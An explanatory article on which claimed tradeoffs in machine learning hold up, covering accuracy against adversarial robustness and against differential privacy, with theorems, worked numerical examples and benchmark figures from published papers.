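# Which claimed tradeoffs in machine learning proved real, and which dissolved

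## What a tradeoff claim says and how it can fail

Machine learning is the fitting of a model, a program with adjustable numbers, to examples. The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of new cases the model gets right. A bank may also need its model to be hard for fraudsters to fool (robustness), to reveal nothing about the customers in its training data (privacy), to be right as often as its stated confidence implies (calibration), to be understandable to a loan officer (interpretability), and to treat men and women alike (fairness). Researchers have often argued that achieving these properties reduces accuracy. A similar claim is that the measures that make an AI system safe also make it less capable, a loss researchers call the alignment tax.

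Two goals trade off when, past some point, a developer can have more of one only by accepting less of the other. The standard way to picture this is the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that nobody can improve on one goal without losing on the other. On a plot with one goal on each axis and a point for each system, the frontier is the outer edge of the points. Only the frontier of all systems that could be built is a limit, and the frontier of systems built so far may lie well inside it.

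### A falling line on a leaderboard

Image classifiers under attack give a good example. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the worst small change open to an adversary. The usual rule caps the change in every pixel: colour values run from 0 to 255, and the adversary may shift each one by, say, 8 steps at most, which a person hardly notices. With g for the classifier, x for an image, y for its right label and ε for the cap,

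clean accuracy = Pr[g(x) = y]

robust accuracy = Pr[g(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x]

The unaltered image is itself one of the x′, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but it can be far lower. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured 93.81% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The main remedy is adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the most damaging change to each training image and trains the model to classify the changed image correctly.

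*RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard for such models. Four of its CIFAR-10 entries, all under the 8-step cap, show how a tradeoff can appear and then move.

| Year of publication | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | no |
| 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | no |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | yes |
| 2021 | 87.33% | 60.73% | no |

The 2018 and 2019 networks share an architecture, but the later one has 2.22 points less clean accuracy and 9.04 points more robust accuracy, a loss of about a quarter of a point for each point gained. A straight line through these two results, extended to a robust accuracy of 65.87%, gives a clean accuracy of roughly 81.8%. The 2020 network reached that level of robustness with 91.10% clean accuracy. The line described the first two networks fairly, and a developer who had to pick one of them in 2019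 did face a tradeoff, but it didn't show what other networks could achieve.

The 2020 network was larger and had extra data, so its results may have depended on those added resources. The 2021 network beats the first two on both goals, and resources are a less likely explanation because it is slightly shallower than either and used no outside images (though its makers did add synthetic ones). A limit may well still exist at higher performance on both goals, but four results are too few to locate it.

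### Defining the other goals

Clean accuracy also has an upper limit. If 70% of patients with certain test results have a disease, the most accurate rule based on those results is to predict the disease for all of them, which is wrong for 30%. The Bayes classifier uses the true probabilities to predict the most likely label for every possible input, so no rule can make fewer errors on clean data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) points out that this classifier need not be robust.

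Privacy has a precise definition that most of the field has settled on. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of a computation's output. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

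Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the pixel cap, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Leaving aside δ, a small allowance for failure, one person's presence in the data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, gives ε = 10 as the usual upper end in deep learning and recommends keeping δ far below one divided by the number of records.

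Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most one, so the hospital can meet the definition by adding random noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, with a typical size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published figure will be off by about ten patients.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that Pr[the prediction is right | stated confidence = p] = p for every p. Calibration does not imply accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't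 help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

An interpretable model is one whose own computation a person can follow, as opposed to a model that comes with a separate, approximate explanation. There is no agreed measure of how far a person can follow a model's computation. Small decision trees usually qualify as interpretable if they are of "reasonable size", an expression that Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, call ill-defined and dependent on context. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, counts the non-zero coefficients of a linear model and the nodes of a tree, but does not try to compare the two counts. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) uses constraints that experts in an industry write down for models used there. Anyone who claims a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability therefore has to choose a stand-in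 for interpretability, and Ferry and colleagues warn that findings depend strongly on that choice.

### How a claimed tradeoff can turn out

A tradeoff is theorem-backed if someone has proved that it holds for every possible method under stated assumptions. For example, when ε and δ are both zero, differential privacy requires a procedure's output to have the same distribution whatever the data, so no procedure that satisfies it can learn anything from them.

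A simple kind of tradeoff theorem also holds for any constraint. Ferry and colleagues note that requiring interpretability can only shrink the set of available models, so it cannot raise the best achievable accuracy on the training data. The argument is sound but doesn't show how large the loss is, and the loss may be zero. It also applies only to training data, and a constraint sometimes improves accuracy on new data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on unperturbed images when they had few training images, most clearly with handwritten digits, and lowered it when they used the full training sets.

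Other tradeoffs appeared only because the methods then in use were far from the best possible. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2013), Dwork and Roth describe differential privacy as "a definition, not an algorithm" and note that many algorithms can meet the definition for the same task, some more accurately than others. A poor result from one algorithm is therefore weak evidence about the definition. The same applies to interpretable models. Many models of a given kind may have nearly the best accuracy on a dataset, and a simple or fair model may be among them. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey of exact search methods, argues that systematically exploring these sets reveals achievable combinations of properties that rule-of-thumb training often obscures.

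A tradeoff can also be removed by reframing, which means defining or measuring one of the goals differently. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, hold that tradeoffs among these goals are "not incidental". On their account, each goal requires the model's behaviour to stay the same under some change: a different person in the training data for privacy, a different sex or race for fairness, a different environment for robustness. Accuracy on the original data, meanwhile, rewards the use of any correlation in that data. They propose measuring accuracy under such changes instead. Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays has learned that images from one scanner mostly show sick patients, because the hospital keeps that scanner on the emergency ward. Removing this cue lowers accuracy at that hospital and raises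 it at hospitals that place their scanners differently. When accuracy is measured across hospitals, it no longer conflicts with robustness. The tradeoff remains for the first hospital if it cares only about its own patients and never moves the scanner. A reframing is therefore only as good as the case for the new goal. This one also changes the meaning of "robustness", from resistance to an adversary to stability across environments.

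Lastly, some losses are resource-dependent, meaning they shrink as data, compute or model size grows. In the hospital example, an error of ten patients is 1% of a count of 1,000 but 0.001% of a count of a million, and each patient has the same privacy in both cases. *How to DP-fy ML* describes model training similarly: with enough data and computation, a private model can often perform nearly as well as a non-private one, so the useful question is how much of each is needed.

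The tradeoff between privacy and accuracy thus falls under two of these headings. A theorem proves the loss of accuracy at ε = 0, while at moderate ε the loss depends on resources. These findings are consistent because they cover different ranges of ε. Many pairs of goals have no settled category. In *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Strobel and Shokri (2022) reviewed the conflicts between privacy and other goals and found a proof that privacy unavoidably conflicts with one of them, exact fairness between groups, in some settings. Methods of training models to resist adversarial changes also made them leak more about their training data, but Strobel and Shokri could not rule out a method that would achieve both robustness and privacy.

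### Some data or all data

A proof that covers every possible method can still apply to very few datasets. Suppose each animal is a single number and the adversary can shift that number by up to 1. If every cat is at 0 and every dog is at 10, a classifier that draws its line at 5 gets everything right, with or without the adversary. If the dogs are at 1 instead, a classifier with perfect clean accuracy must answer "cat" at 0 and "dog" at 1, so the adversary can reduce its robust accuracy to zero by moving each cat to 1 and each dog to 0. Always answering "cat" raises robust accuracy to 50% but lowers clean accuracy to 50%.

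The crowded version proves that clean and robust accuracy conflict for every classifier on at least one distribution of data. The spread-out version shows that they don't conflict on every distribution. The published theorems on robustness are similar. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which every classifier must trade one for the other, while Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can have both whenever the classes are far enough apart. Both results are correct, but the two groups differ over which kind of distribution real photographs resemble, and that can't be settled by proof. The result about privacy at ε = 0, by contrast, holds for every distribution.

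### Worst cases and averages

Clean accuracy is an average over cases, so a model may fail badly on a few and still score well. Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, because its inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs nobody will ever collect. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, note that the standard method sets the noise according to the largest effect one record could have on any dataset, which may be much more noise than the data at hand require. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from protecting against unlikely cases. Robust accuracy combines the two by averaging over images while considering the worst change to each.

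It would be easier to protect most people and accept a few exposures. Dwork and Roth take this "just a few" view seriously, as a social judgment about harms and benefits, but they observe that the unusual people left exposed may be those who need privacy most. One crude version of this approach publishes a small random sample of the records in full. If an agency with a million records publishes 100 of them, the average person has a one in 10,000 risk of exposure, and 100 people lose their privacy entirely. In the formula above, δ would be about one in 10,000. That is 100 times one divided by the number of records, which puts it far outside the recommended range.

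The choice also arises within a single property. Guo and colleagues describe two ways to score calibration, both of which sort predictions into bins by stated confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. Suppose a model makes 900 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 90% of them right, then makes 100 at 99% confidence and gets 79% right. The expected error is 0.02 and the maximum error is 0.20. A developer who reports the expected error and a hospital that worries about the maximum can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether much calibration was lost.

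### What each kind of evidence can establish

Only a theorem can rule out every method, including those nobody has invented. But its conclusion may not hold in practice if its assumptions are false, and checking them requires measurement. Yang and colleagues, for example, could measure how far apart the classes lie in image datasets, but not in the unseen distribution those images came from.

A single trained model that does well on both goals disproves a supposed limit at that level of performance. Failed experiments, however many, don't prove that the limit exists, because an untried method might succeed. Experiments are also the best way to find out how much a particular technique hurts performance, because the experimenter can train the same model with and without it.

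Benchmarks map the frontier of existing systems by running many models through the same test, but the size of the accuracy loss they show depends on which models are compared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. For the 98 models tested on CIFAR-10 under the 8-step cap, clean accuracy was on average 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary model on record, and 7.59 points below that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The 12.01-point gap is closer to what a user gives up by choosing an average robust model over the best ordinary one, while the 7.59-point gap is closer to the loss from adversarial training itself. Neither gap is a bound on future models. The robust accuracies are also estimates, and the true figures can be lower but not higher, because the definition covers every permitted change and the benchmark tries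 only those that four attack methods can find.

Released systems show what organisations achieve under real budgets and deadlines, with real users, but they are poor evidence about causes. A new model that is both safer and more capable than the last one was usually also trained with more data, more compute and a different recipe, and its safety measures may have made it worse in ways that the other changes hid. Measuring an alignment tax requires the same model without the safety measure, which companies seldom release.

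## Theorems on robustness and accuracy

In the example with cats at 0 and dogs at 1, the adversary could move each animal exactly onto the other. Photographs have thousands of features, and photographs of different animals are rarely close enough in all of them for this to work. Tsipras and colleagues showed that an adversary can still do almost as much damage by changing every feature slightly.

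### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak: each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that reports the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

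An adversary who can shift every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06·y from each weak feature, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the opposite class, so the averaging classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone has accuracy p with or without the adversary. At p = 0.95, a developer can have 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked data, or 99.9% on clean data and almost zero on attacked data.

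Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this choice. For ε ≥ 2η and p of at least one half,

if clean accuracy ≥ 1 − δ, then robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which the classifier based on x₁ reaches.

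The proof is short. Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where x₁ is right, and B its error rate on clean inputs where x₁ is wrong. Then

clean error = p·A + (1 − p)·B

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)·A + p·B

The second line holds because the attack makes an input with a right x₁ look like a clean input from the opposite class with a wrong x₁. The classifier can't tell them apart, so it gives the same answers to both, and an answer that is wrong for the clean input is right for the attacked one. Accuracy under attack can therefore be at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. With p = 0.95, a classifier that never errs when x₁ is right has a clean error of 1% when B is 0.2, and its accuracy under attack is then 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

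The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's form or the amount of data, so the theorem covers every classifier, linear or not, even with unlimited data. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, describe it more narrowly, as a result about linear classifiers. They may have had in mind a companion theorem in the original paper, which concerns a linear method, the support vector machine. On these data, ordinary training gives that method less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it standard and robust accuracy of p.

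### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its answer changes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used it to split robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of clean inputs that it gets right but that are within ε of the decision boundary, so the adversary can push them across. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, whose robust accuracy was zero, has a natural error of 6.19% and a boundary error of 93.81%, so nearly all of its failures under attack are on inputs it classifies correctly when they are clean.

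The equation holds for every classifier on every distribution, so it can't show by itself that a tradeoff exists. Zhang and colleagues used it to design a training method, TRADES, which penalises wrong answers on clean images and, separately, any difference between the answers on an image and on its altered copies. The developer sets the relative weight of the two penalties.

They also give an example where the two kinds of error do conflict. Stripes of width ε divide the interval from 0 to 1 and alternate between negative and positive labels. The most accurate classifier labels every stripe correctly, so it has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. Each point's position determines its label here, so classes that touch are enough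 to cause the conflict, even without noisy labels.

### The number of examples needed

Robustness can make it harder to learn from a limited sample, even where it does not conflict with accuracy in principle. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, with centres on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance √d from it. The standard deviation of each feature is at most a constant times the fourth root of d. One labelled example is then enough, with high probability, to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% clean error. The example points only roughly towards its class centre, but its features tend to agree slightly with those of new cases from the same class, and this agreement adds up over many features.

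An adversary can cancel those small agreements one feature at a time. When the noise is at the top of the permitted range, the number of examples n needed for a robust classifier satisfies

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ C · ε²√d

where c and C are constants and ε lies between a small multiple of 1/d^(1/4) and 1/4. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm. With fewer examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, quadrupling the number of features roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

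The upper bound shows that this tradeoff depends on the number of examples. With enough of them, the average of the data gives a classifier with at most 1% robust error. Tsipras and colleagues note that their own construction differs in that more data do not help.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed data in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each altered feature back to +1 or −1 needs no more than ordinary learning does. They suggest that this helps explain the early success of robust training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images completely but classified only 47% of attacked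 test images correctly, as would be expected if it had too few training examples.

A weaker conflict between accuracy and robustness can remain as data accumulate. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a range of attack sizes for which no classifier can learn at the best possible rate on both clean and attacked inputs across a family of distributions. This limits how quickly the two errors approach their minimum values but doesn't set a permanent gap between them.

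### Classes that lie far apart

Yang and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when classes are far enough apart. Suppose every possible input of one class is at least 2r from every possible input of any other class, and an adversary can move an input by less than r. A classifier that picks the class nearest to the input then has 100% clean and robust accuracy, because a clean input is at distance 0 from its own class, and a moved input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others.

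To check whether real images meet this condition, they measured the smallest distance between differently labelled images in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (which groups similar classes from a large photograph collection). They defined distance as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem requires the smallest distance to be at least twice the adversary's cap ε.

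| Dataset | Cap ε | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Training distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

All four datasets pass once a few bad examples are removed. Yang and colleagues excluded three of the 73,257 images in SVHN, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, and a similarly small number in Restricted ImageNet. They concluded that the tradeoff comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification. They also built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

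The measurements support only the conclusion that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the sampled images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that extending this beyond the sample requires assuming that the datasets are representative. A distance of 0.212 means that two images differ by at least 54 of the 255 colour steps in at least one place, and images with thousands of colour values can easily do so. A sample from the distribution constructed by Tsipras and colleagues would also be separated, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that distribution. With the numbers used above and 50,000 examples, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, which is over 60 times the adversary's cap of 0.06.

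### Simple models and hard computations

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, instead cites human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist, since people seem to recognise images robustly. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that people score below machine learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that good robust accuracy is possible, but not that it can be combined with the highest clean accuracy.

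Nakkiran proposed that the conflict may exist only among models that are too simple. Suppose each of n features equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. Adding up the features gives a very accurate linear classifier when n is large, because the sum is typically about 0.02n in the right direction. An adversary who can shift each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 0.5n and reverse the answer. No linear classifier does well against this adversary, and among those that simply add up a chosen subset of the features, Nakkiran proved a tradeoff:

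robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive constant γ. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%. But a classifier that rounds each feature to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely and is as accurate as before. The tradeoff is theorem-backed for the simple models and absent for slightly more complex ones.

Rounding takes little computation, but robustness can require far more. In another of Nakkiran's examples, an input consists of a string of bits z and one extra number that reveals the label, which is a function g(z). An ordinary classifier reads the label from the extra number and makes no errors. The adversary can erase that number but not the bits, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z), and Nakkiran chooses a g that takes exponential time to compute. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists, but it would take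 too long to run on long inputs. Nakkiran doubts that functions this hard occur in nature and suggests that a g too hard for the networks in use would be enough to create the tradeoff.

The same distinction limits what class separation can guarantee. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that some well-separated classes require a standard neural network of exponential size to classify robustly. In the worst case, even clean accuracy alone requires a network that large. Ordinary networks easily reach clean accuracy on real images, so real images must have helpful structure beyond separation. Training can also fail to find a robust classifier of manageable size. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) shows that, for data in well-separated clusters, an idealised form of ordinary training on small networks leads to solutions that are accurate on new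 data but easy to attack, even though robust classifiers exist.

### Small perturbations and smooth predictors

Morris and colleagues set aside these practical limits and ask how far the best robust classifier must differ from the Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible clean accuracy. They consider two-class problems, allow any classifier, and assume unlimited data. They prove that, within any bounded region, the distance between the two classifiers' decision regions is at most C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most Cε if it is smooth. The constant C depends on the distribution, and in the smooth case it typically grows in proportion to the number of features.

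The paper calls this distance geometric accuracy. Although it is not an error rate, a small distance implies a small loss of clean accuracy under the paper's assumptions. Close to the Bayes boundary, both labels are almost equally likely, so choosing the wrong one adds little error. Moving the boundary by a small distance w changes predictions only in a band of about that width, and the loss of clean accuracy within the region is of order w². With a smooth boundary, the loss is therefore of order ε².

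The result requires the probability densities of the two classes to be continuous, with some data everywhere. The difference between the densities must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The construction of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet these conditions because x₁ takes only two values. Even if it did, the two results would be compatible, because Morris and colleagues describe what happens on a fixed distribution as ε shrinks, while the proof by Tsipras and colleagues requires an ε of at least 2η.

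For finite data, Morris and colleagues make a stronger assumption: within a bounded domain, both classes must have a density above some positive level everywhere. Every possible input can then occur with either label, which is the opposite of separation. The number of examples must also be at least of order ε^(−Cd), where C is now between 3/2 and 3. Ignoring constant factors, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples for 10 features and ε = 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at the usual limit of ε = 8/255, the required number of examples has nearly 7,000 digits even when C = 3/2. The guarantee is therefore of no practical use for images, although a network that exploits their structure might need far fewer examples.

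Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, which first appeared in 2024, seems from its title to contradict these positive results. The tradeoff it proves is conditional: robustness costs accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, meaning that every such predictor changes its output sharply under small changes to typical inputs. For classification, the sum of clean error and robust error is at least as large as each of two quantities:

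- the share of inputs within ε of the classifier's decision boundary
- the chance that two independent labels for the same input disagree

If 70% of patients with certain test results have a disease, two patients picked at random from this group have different diagnoses 42% of the time, so the two errors must add up to at least 42% in this group. The bound based on the boundary also follows from the split by Zhang and colleagues, since an input near the boundary is either already misclassified or counted in the boundary error.

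Bahmani's results also apply to predicting quantities. In linear regression with uncorrelated features of equal variance and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, robustness can fail once the adversary can shift each feature by much more than 1/√d. The small shifts in Tsipras and colleagues' construction also shrink as 1/√d. These results are compatible with the theorem on separated classes. Yang and colleagues' distance-based classifier comes from a smooth function and has no clean inputs near its boundary, so both of Bahmani's lower bounds can be zero.

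### Overlap within the adversary's reach

The data in the two groups of theorems differ in how much of one class the adversary can make indistinguishable from another. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses the fact that if an adversary can turn an input from each class into the same altered input, any classifier gets at most one of the two right. Pairing up as much of the two classes as possible in this way gives a lower limit on robust error, which some classifier attains if its form is unrestricted. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) likewise derives limits for all classifiers from the geometry of the two classes.

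When the classes are more than 2ε apart, there are no such pairs and the limit is zero, as in the theorem of Yang and colleagues. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, the adversary can give the weak features the same distribution in both classes. Only x₁ remains informative, so the lowest possible robust error is 1 − p.

A tradeoff is unavoidable only if the classes overlap, but overlap doesn't guarantee one, because the same classifier may have both the highest standard accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives formulas for two classes with normal distributions of equal spread. If the classes are equally common and the adversary is too weak to merge their centres, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one, so the overlap lowers both accuracies without creating a tradeoff between them.

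If one class is rarer, the most accurate boundary differs from the most robust one. Suppose a single normally distributed measurement has mean 1 in the 10% of patients who are ill and mean −1 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and an adversary can shift it by 0.5. The most accurate rule diagnoses illness above 1.10, while the most robust rule does so above 2.20. Switching from the first threshold to the second raises robust accuracy from 87.8% to 90.1% and lowers clean accuracy from 93.0% to 91.1%.

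Unequal noise can have the same effect even when the classes are equally common. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the best robust classifier for such data. For independent features, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its signal divided by its variance. The robust classifier first adds a constant to every variance, and the constant grows with the adversary's strength. This makes the classifier rely less on low-noise features, and it loses some clean accuracy unless the informative features all have the same variance.

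Theorems prove the tradeoff for data with this kind of overlap, but in principle it does not exist for classes that are far enough apart. No theorem establishes a conflict for photographs under the usual small changes. The measured separations and human vision make a large unavoidable loss less plausible, but do not rule it out. Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, though Bunzel found a smaller gap in recent models. The gap could come from overlap, too few examples, or unsuitable models or training methods.

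## Theorems on privacy and accuracy

Differential privacy limits what a procedure can learn from any dataset, however its classes are distributed. In most theorems on how much it reduces accuracy, neighbouring datasets have the same size n and differ in one record. As before, ε is the privacy parameter.

### Why privacy must cost something

Any dataset of n records can be turned into any other of the same size by replacing one record at a time, in at most n steps. If δ = 0, each step can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so n steps can change it by a factor of at most e^(nε). At ε = 0 this factor is 1, so a procedure that ignores each individual record can learn nothing from all of them together. A small positive ε is almost as restrictive when data are scarce. With 100 records and ε = 0.01, an output that has a 10% probability on one dataset has at most a 27%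 probability on any other.

The same factor gives a minimum number of records. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, outline the standard proof, known as a packing argument. Suppose there are N possible answers, and each is the only right one for some dataset of size n. On any particular dataset, at least one of the answers has a probability of 1/N or less. On the dataset where that answer is right, a procedure that succeeds two-thirds of the time must give it with a probability of at least 2/3. Hence

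2/3 ≤ e^(nε)/N, so n ≥ ln(2N/3)/ε

To pick out one of a million possible answers at ε = 0.1, a private procedure needs at least 135 records.

### A private mean

Suppose n people each report a number between 0 and 1, and a researcher wants to publish the mean. Replacing one person's number changes the mean by at most 1/n. As with the hospital's count of diabetes patients, adding Laplace noise is enough for differential privacy, here with a typical size of 1/(εn), or 1/n at ε = 1. If the researcher wants to estimate the mean of the population these people came from, sampling also adds a standard error of up to 0.5/√n.

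| People n | Privacy noise, 1/n | Sampling error, 0.5/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The noise is a fifth of the sampling error at n = 100 and a fiftieth at n = 10,000. Because independent errors partly cancel, privacy raises the combined standard error at n = 100 only from 0.050 to about 0.052. Stronger privacy requires more data to bring the noise down to the size of the sampling error. The two are equal when n = 4/ε², which is 400 people at ε = 0.1 and 40,000 at ε = 0.01. A researcher who wants the exact mean of these 100 people has no sampling error, so the noise of 0.01 is the entire error.

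### Many attributes at once

Privacy requires more data when each record contains many attributes. Suppose each person answers d yes-or-no questions, and an analyst wants to estimate the share of "yes" answers to every question to within 1/3. Without privacy, a random sample of about log d people is enough. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) proved that a differentially private procedure needs about √d people, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), it needs about d people. For a million questions, ignoring constant factors, these formulas give roughly 14, 1,000 and 1,000,000 people.

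The proof relies on fingerprinting codes, a tool for catching film pirates. A distributor hides a different string of d bits in each customer's copy. Customers who collude can mix their strings to disguise a pirate copy, but wherever all their strings have the same bit, the pirate copy must have it too. A fingerprinting code is a set of strings that lets the distributor identify at least one colluder from the pirate copy, while almost never accusing an innocent customer.

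Now let each record in a dataset be one customer's string. If a procedure estimates the average at every position to within 1/3, its estimate is above one half wherever all the strings have a 1 and below one half wherever they all have a 0. Rounding the estimates therefore produces a valid pirate copy, from which the distributor can identify someone in the dataset. If that person's record had been replaced, the distributor would almost never have accused them, so the output depends too heavily on one record to be private. Good codes for n customers need only about n² bits, so this attack succeeds unless n is larger than about √d.

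Extra data do not always make the cost negligible, even when they drive the error to zero. Bun and colleagues also considered large sets of Q questions about combinations of attributes, each of which the analyst wants answered to within α. For some such sets, the number of people needed is

- about log Q/α² without privacy
- about √d · log Q/(α²ε) with privacy

As α shrinks, both numbers grow at the same rate. For a given number of people, the private error is therefore about d^(1/4)/√ε times the ordinary error, which is a factor of 10 for 10,000 attributes at ε = 1. The result applies only when Q is at least d/α², so the analyst must ask more questions as the required accuracy rises.

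### Models with many parameters

Training usually means choosing p parameters to minimise a loss, a measure of error averaged over the training examples. In linear and logistic regression the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so the search can't get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. The parameters that exactly minimise a loss can reveal a training record. For example, the median of a list minimises the total distance to the numbers on it, and if the list has an odd length, the median is one of those numbers.

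Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out how much privacy must add to a convex loss in the worst case. With the loss and the parameters scaled to a standard size, it adds about √p/(εn) per training example, or p/(εn) if δ = 0. No private algorithm can do better on every dataset, and they gave algorithms that match these bounds up to logarithmic factors. One of them repeatedly picks a random record, calculates which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss on it, and makes that change with random noise added. DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for training private neural networks, works similarly. Some cases are easier, and Bassily and colleagues mention earlier bounds that do not grow with p for some models trained with a penalty on large parameters.

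These figures are for the training data. For new data, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019) proved in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* that the lowest possible excess loss is about 1/√n or √p/(εn), whichever is larger. The first term applies even without privacy. At ε = 1 and ignoring constants, the terms compare as follows.

| Parameters p | Examples n | Ordinary term, 1/√n | Privacy term, √p/n |
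|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

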